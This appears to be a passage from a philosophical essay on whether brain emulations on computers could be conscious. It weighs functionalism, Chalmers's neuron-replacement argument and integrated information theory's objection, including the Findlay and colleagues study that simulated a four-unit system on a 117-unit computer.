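The neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru object that brain processes run continuously and that their levels cannot be separated. The second claim directly challenges scale separation, Koene's assumption that one level of description is enough.

Continuity is the easier problem for an emulator, because a modeller can shorten the time steps until the remaining error is smaller than the brain's own noise. Chalmers also appealed to noise, writing that "a close approximation is as good as the real thing" for duplicating cognitive capacities (quoted in a discussion of Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*).

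That remark covers cognitive capacities, and experience might require a closer match. Kanai and Ma therefore assume that the difference between two systems' experiences is at most L × d, where d is the difference between the systems' organisation, on some suitable measure, and L is a fixed number. A nearly perfect emulation would then have nearly the same experience. This assumption is reasonable, but they give no value for L. If L were very large, an approximation that is good enough for behaviour could still be too coarse for experience. They have also worked out their definitions only for deterministic systems that have finitely many states and change in separate steps, which does not describe a brain.

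If experience requires truly continuous processes, that rules out digital computers but not analogue hardware. Silicon chips do not have to operate digitally. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure reprogrammable chips. Some configurations worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room.

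The problem of levels is more serious. Seth explains it through informational closure. A level of description is closed if knowing the finer details would not improve predictions at that level. Ordinary software is closed by design, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing the voltage in every transistor. Nobody designed the brain that way, and Seth thinks it may partly or wholly lack closure. *Is the mind a program?* states that emulation therefore requires an abstraction of the brain that is simple enough for a computer to run and still brings about a human experience.

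Seth also draws on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation", which cannot be separated from the hardware that performs it. Portable software needs constant error correction, which uses energy. Since brains use so little energy, their computations are probably not portable. Wang (2026) applies a similar idea to mind uploading and concludes that abstract replication cannot reconstruct consciousness. But the energy argument mainly shows that the brain did not evolve to be easy to copy. Someone might still copy it using much more energy, for instance by simulating the temperature of one of Thompson's chips along with its circuits.

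How much this matters depends on how much molecular detail the brain's function depends on. The fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues suggests that closure holds at least roughly in the circuits for feeding and grooming. If a few chemical details matter elsewhere, emulation is harder but still possible. If every molecule matters, emulation is hopeless in practice on any hardware, and physically reproducing all the molecular processes would mean building another brain.

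Kanai and Ma leave open which level of description matters for experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of level as central to the disagreement over whether AI is conscious. It distinguishes five levels: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. Its authors include Seth and several researchers at Google DeepMind.

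### Replacing neurons one at a time

The replies so far mostly defend functionalism against objections. The main argument in its favour is the thought experiment in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers wants to show that a system's functional organisation fully determines its experience, so he supposes the opposite, that a silicon copy of a brain could have the same organisation and feel nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

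1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a chip that has the same connections and responds to every input as the neuron did. The person's behaviour stays the same.
2. They repeat this until the whole brain is silicon. The person still behaves in the same way, and still says the same things about experience.
3. The person had experience at the start and, by supposition, has none at the end. It must have either vanished suddenly or faded.
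4. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron ended all of it, which is hard to believe.
5. If it faded, then at some stage the person had only a dim experience of red but sincerely described it as vivid, while thinking as clearly as ever. This is also hard to believe.
6. So the experience probably persisted, and the silicon copy has it too.

The "dancing qualia" of the title come from a companion argument, in which control of the person switches back and forth between the living brain and the silicon copy. If the two had different experiences, the person's experience would change with every switch without the person ever noticing.

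In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff imagines replacing a chunk of brain with a device that has the same causal relations with the rest. The hippocampal chip in Berger's rats was a crude version of such a device. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) adds a patient who rejects functionalism because he supports integrated information theory, and who learns of the replacement only after the operation. He must then disbelieve the facts about his brain, stop claiming to be conscious, or change his mind about functionalism.

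Seth makes two main objections. The first, which he takes from Block, is that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the substrate, it would change as chips replaced neurons, and the person might not notice the change. The second, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is that no chip could do everything a neuron does. Metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing would make the partly silicon brain work differently and eventually behave differently, so there would be no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

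Godfrey-Smith's objection is a good defence of the weak form of biological naturalism. Step 1 of the thought experiment stipulates that a chip can do all of a neuron's work, which is what a weak naturalist denies. The thought experiment therefore tests only the strong form, according to which experience would disappear even if the chips worked perfectly.

Chalmers's argument has some force against the strong form of the objection. It doesn't strictly beg the question, because Chalmers considers the possibility that experience fades and gives a reason to reject it. But that reason depends on trusting what the half-silicon person says. People are usually right about whether their experience is vivid, but everyone who has given such a report had a living brain. A naturalist who doubts that silicon can feel may also doubt that introspection stays reliable once chips do part of it.

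Mogensen argues that one can resist the conclusion without accepting such a large error. He assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that the neural activity behind it has a particular kind of holistic structure. If so, there might be no definite answer at some stages to whether the person is conscious, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. And if experience depends on brain activity as a whole, it need not grow dimmer with each chip. Chalmers's argument therefore makes the strong form harder to believe but does not refute it.

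Even if the argument succeeds, it applies most directly to a brain in which every neuron has its own chip, physically connected to the others. In an ordinary computer running an emulation, the processors calculate the values of many neurons in turn and store the results in memory, so the machine's parts don't have to be connected the way neurons are.

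## The objection from integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the University of Wisconsin neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the irreducible cause-effect structure of a physical system. According to IIT, whether a machine has experience therefore depends heavily on how its parts are physically connected. This leads to an objection to emulation that does not assume consciousness requires living tissue. An ordinary computer could reproduce all of a brain's states and transitions and still have the wrong pattern of causes and effects among its own parts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* therefore distinguishes IIT from both functionalism and biological naturalism.

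### From experience to Φ

IIT starts from five properties that its supporters believe every experience has. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, explain how each one becomes a requirement on the physical system that has the experience:

| Property of experience | Requirement on the system |
|---|---|
| It exists for its own subject | The system must affect itself |
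| It is this particular experience | Its present state must pick out a particular cause and effect |
| It is unified | Its causal power must not reduce to that of separate parts |
| It has definite limits | It must consist of a definite set of units |
| It has a structure | Subsets of its units must have their own, related causes and effects |

For example, nobody sees the left and right halves of a scene as two separate experiences, so the system must not split into two independent halves.

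To check this, a theorist describes the system as a set of units, each either on or off, and lists the probability of each next state given each present state. The theorist then works out what difference it would make to cut the influence of some units in a set on the others. If any cut makes no difference, the set does not count as one system. Otherwise, the difference made by the least damaging cut shows how irreducible the set is.

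Many overlapping sets may pass this test, but only the most irreducible one counts as a complex in IIT. The comparison also covers different grains, or scales of description. A unit might be one transistor at a fine grain, or a group of transistors over a longer time at a coarser grain. Φ (phi) is the sum of the irreducibility of all the causes and effects within the complex and of the relations between them. This sum is supposed to be the amount of consciousness. Marshall and colleagues write φs for the number used to identify the complex, whereas earlier versions of IIT used Φ for both purposes.

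These calculations depend on what the units could do as well as what they are doing, so a silent neuron that could fire contributes to experience, but one that an experimenter has disabled does not.

### Two machines with the same transition function

A small example shows how two machines can have the same transition function but different values of Φ. Each machine has two switches and cycles through four states in a fixed order. In machine 1, the right switch flips at every step, and the left switch flips whenever the right one was on. In machine 2, the left switch copies the right one's previous position, and the right switch takes the opposite of the left one's previous position. The table lists the left switch's position first, with 1 for on.

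| State | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 00 | 00 |
| Second | 01 | 01 |
| Third | 10 | 11 |
| Fourth | 11 | 10 |

Both machines return to the first state after the fourth. If each had a lamp that lit up in its third state, an observer who saw only the lamps could not tell the machines apart. But in machine 1 the right switch does not depend on the left one, so cutting any influence of left on right changes nothing, and the pair is not a single system. In machine 2 each switch depends on the other, so every cut makes a difference.

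Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, states the general result that two systems can share all their whole-system state transitions and still differ in integrated information. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on a system's causal structure rather than on what it does.

This does not yet refute Koene, who would divide a brain into many small boxes and copy the function of each. A functionalist who counts the role of each switch can also agree that the two machines differ. An ordinary computer is a harder case for Koene, because it can represent every neuron separately and still fail IIT's test.

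### A computer that simulates four units

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that digital computers "would experience next to nothing" even if they ran faithful simulations of the human brain. They expected such a computer to break down into many tiny complexes. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, explains that they expected this because each transistor's behavior depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine.

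That reason is not enough by itself, because a network can have a high Φ even if each unit is connected only to its neighbours. Computers also contain feedback and memory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that David Chalmers asked on Twitter why IIT should rule out consciousness in von Neumann machines, which are computers that fetch instructions and data from memory and execute the instructions in a processor.

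Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, gave a detailed answer for a very small case. Tononi and Koch were among the co-authors. The system to be simulated had four on/off units, called P, Q, R and S. The computer that simulated it had 117 units, and according to Marshall and colleagues it worked as follows:

1. Four data registers held the current states of P, Q, R and S.
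2. Other registers held the program, which was a table of the four-unit system's transitions.
3. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among inputs, combined the current state with the table to find the next state.
4. Buffers stored the result until a clock let the data registers change.

The computer needed eight updates to simulate one step of the original system, and it reproduced the original's sequence of states. The four original units formed a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole had a φs of 0 and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6.

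The researchers then simulated a different four-unit system, which followed Rule 110. Its cause-effect structure was very different from the first system's, but the computer's structure stayed simple and much the same. This makes sense because loading a new program changes the contents of the registers, not the wiring between them. Even when the researchers grouped the computer's parts into larger units, the computer did not reproduce the structure of the system it simulated.

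This is a good demonstration of what IIT implies, but it is not evidence that IIT is true. It also covers only a tiny computer of 117 on/off units. Even that system has about 10^35 possible states, and Marshall and colleagues could use shortcuts only because so much of its activity passes through a few bottlenecks. They argue that a larger computer of the same design would break up in the same way. That is plausible, but a human brain emulation would probably run on many processors, and nobody could calculate the exact Φ of such a machine. Findlay and colleagues write only that a computer could "possibly" simulate the neurons in a brain without replicating its experience.

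### Neuromorphic hardware

The objection applies only to particular kinds of machine, and IIT does not require a mind to be biological. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain whose causal structure was very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. The obvious candidate for such a brain is neuromorphic hardware, which has physical parts and connections laid out like neurons and synapses.

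Marshall and colleagues are more cautious. They propose to model a neuromorphic computer while it simulates a small system, and they think the computer might have almost no cause-effect structure, a rich structure unrelated to the simulated system, or one that matches it. The result would depend on the details of the hardware. For example, a chip that used one circuit to update many simulated neurons in turn would have the same bottleneck as an ordinary computer.

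IIT is therefore consistent with Koene's conclusion that a mind is not tied to biology, but not with his reason for it. Under IIT, preserving the brain's functions would not guarantee that experience survived. Koene and Keith Wiley wrote in 2015 that a software simulation should be enough, which IIT contradicts. But Koene remarked in his 2014 interview that engineers could build processors to fit the functions researchers had identified. If the physical connections between those processors also followed the brain's, the result might meet IIT's conditions for experience.

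Someone who accepted IIT could therefore still pursue emulation, using the same scans and recordings to find the transition and update functions. The main difference is that the final machine would need physical connections where an ordinary computer needs only stored numbers, though it might not need them everywhere. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, and IIT predicts that they contribute nothing to a person's experience. An ordinary computer could presumably simulate the cerebellum without any loss of experience, as long as it sent the right signals to the rest of the machine.

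### The case for and against Φ

The strength of the objection depends on whether Φ measures consciousness. IIT's supporters point out that the cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum is made up of separate modules that have little influence on each other. IIT also explains why people can lose consciousness in a seizure, when neurons are very active but their activity follows so few patterns that there is little information to integrate.

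The best evidence for IIT probably comes from the perturbational complexity index, which measures how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. Marshall and colleagues report that the index reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states, including under anaesthesia and in patients with brain injuries, and that IIT had predicted the underlying pattern.

This supports what Albantakis calls "weak" IIT, the idea that measures of integration track consciousness in people. The objection to emulation depends on "strong" IIT, which identifies experience with cause-effect structure in any system. A functionalist can accept the weak version, because an anaesthetised brain also stops performing many of its functions. An experiment could favour strong IIT only if it changed a brain's integration without changing its functions.

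*The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) argues that even the evidence from brains is weaker than it looks. Cerullo invented a deliberately trivial rival theory in which consciousness is the amount of information travelling in feedback loops. It makes the same predictions as IIT for the cerebellum and for patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres. His criticism is fair for those two cases, but he does not show that his theory would also predict the loss of consciousness in seizures.

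The most damaging criticism comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014) that IIT would give some simple circuits far more consciousness than any human. His examples included a circuit that corrects errors in data. He then published Tononi's answer with a rejoinder in *Giulio Tononi and Me* (2014).

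Tononi accepted the conclusion and offered an even simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The grid's Φ is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a million gates would have a Φ of about 1,000, and adding more gates would increase it without limit. A single line of gates, however long, would have only a tiny Φ. Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide here, as it was when people thought the Sun went round the Earth, and that we should test a theory against facts such as those about sleep, seizures and the cerebellum.

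Aaronson replied that people need some clear cases to know what they mean by "consciousness". If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, he argued, the sensible response would be to replace the thermometer. He also accused Tononi of inconsistency. If intuition cannot show that the grid is unconscious, it cannot show that the cerebellum is unconscious either, because the cerebellum might have experiences inaccessible to the rest of the brain.

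Aaronson's point about the cerebellum matters for emulation because the medical evidence shows only that the cerebellum adds little to the patient's own experience. It does not show that a system with a low Φ has no experience, which is what the objection claims about computers. Attaching an enormous grid to a computer could give it a high Φ, but according to IIT the resulting experience would have the grid's structure and nothing to do with the person in the emulation.

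Cerullo suggests that Φ measures a kind of "protoconsciousness" unconnected with awareness, memory or planning. If so, a computer's low Φ would not show that an emulation running on it lacked ordinary consciousness. But the suggestion partly assumes that ordinary consciousness accompanies cognitive functions, and supporters of IIT deny that such functions are enough for consciousness.

### Reports that stay the same

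An emulation on an ordinary computer would describe its experiences exactly as the person would, whatever its Φ. Several critics use this against IIT. Cerullo adapts the thought experiment in which electronic devices gradually replace a person's neurons. The original applies most directly to chips wired together like neurons. Cerullo extends it to ordinary computers by having the devices in the head only exchange radio signals with a von Neumann computer, which does the calculations. IIT implies that the person's experience would disappear while they went on describing it as usual.

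Shanahan imagines that Tononi undergoes the replacement, and that doctors can switch him back to his biological neurons. They torture him while the digital neurons are in control. According to IIT, he feels nothing at the time, but after the switch back he remembers terrible pain. Shanahan asks whether Tononi would accept $10,000 to go through it again if the doctors erased the memory first, and doubts that anyone would agree. Refusing would not show that IIT is false, because even someone who was 90% sure of the theory might sensibly refuse to risk being tortured.

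Shanahan's argument about self-knowledge is better. IIT takes it as certain that a person knows they are conscious. But nobody learns this by measuring their own Φ, and the digital copy says the same things through a process that matches the person's step by step, so it is hard to see how Φ could justify the person's claim to be conscious but not the copy's.

Shanahan admits that functionalism has a similar problem, since people have no direct access to their brain's functional organisation either. But I think the problem is worse for IIT.

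Functionalists hold that any system with the right organisation is conscious, and that its reports of experience are therefore true. According to IIT, the same reasoning produces a true report in the brain and a false one in the computer.

In 2019 Doerig and colleagues developed a related objection, the unfolding argument. It replaces a network that contains feedback with one in which signals travel in only one direction. Kanai and Ma illustrate this with their device that stores two bits, x and y. The unfolded version has a separate x and y for every time step, and each part calculates its value once. It gives the same outputs as the original until it runs out of parts. Unfolding one hour of behaviour in a network that updated every millisecond would require 3.6 million copies of the network. Nobody could do this with a brain, but the argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

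The unfolded network has a Φ of zero. Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could show that the feedback was necessary for consciousness, since the unfolded network would give the same reports as the original. Albantakis replies that they ignore first-person experience. Healthy adults can check from their own experience that their reports are true, and nothing comparable supports the reports of the unfolded network. Researchers can therefore test IIT on people before applying it to machines. This is a reasonable way to test any theory of consciousness, but researchers cannot use it to decide between IIT and a functionalist theory that fits the human evidence equally well.

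The unfolding argument also gives Koene only limited support, because it concerns systems with equal input-output behaviour, whereas his emulation also copies the brain's internal transitions. Kanai and Ma point out that fixing a single part of the original device would hold y at 1, but the unfolded device would need a different part fixed for every time step. A functionalist who cares about internal causal roles can therefore agree with IIT that the unfolded network might lack experience. And if reports are the only evidence, they cannot show that Koene is right to care about internal transitions either.

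### Which grain counts

Kanai and Ma reply to IIT more directly by questioning its choice of units. Supporters of IIT usually begin with a computer's hardware elements, but Kanai and Ma argue that this is an outsider's way of dividing up the machine. The units that matter might instead be combinations of elements. In the 117-unit computer, the four data registers change every eight updates just as P, Q, R and S change at every step. Altering one register would also alter the later states in the same way. At that coarser grain, the computer arguably has the organisation of the system it simulates.

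IIT allows coarser units, but Marshall and colleagues require each one to have irreducible causal power of its own. Otherwise, they argue, a theorist could build a unified system out of parts that were not themselves unified. When they applied this rule, the computer's units did not correspond to the functions the computer was performing.

The other disagreement is about exclusion, IIT's rule that experience exists only at the grain and in the set of units with the greatest irreducibility. Kanai and Ma leave open whether one machine can have experience at several grains at once, though they do not claim that the rule is false. If one machine can, the small complexes in a computer's hardware would not prevent an emulation from having experience at a coarser grain.

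The argument for exclusion is rather weak. A person's experience may well have definite limits, but this does not rule out experience in larger or smaller systems that overlap with the person's brain. Cerullo describes an awkward consequence of exclusion that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel pointed out. If a tiny organism became part of someone's brain and the combined system had a higher Φ, the larger system's consciousness would immediately replace the person's own.

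However, rejecting exclusion alone would not show that an emulation on an ordinary computer is conscious. Kanai and Ma would still need a rule for deciding which grains count, and they say they do not have one. They mention integrated information as a possible criterion, but adopting it could lead back to IIT's conclusion about the computer.
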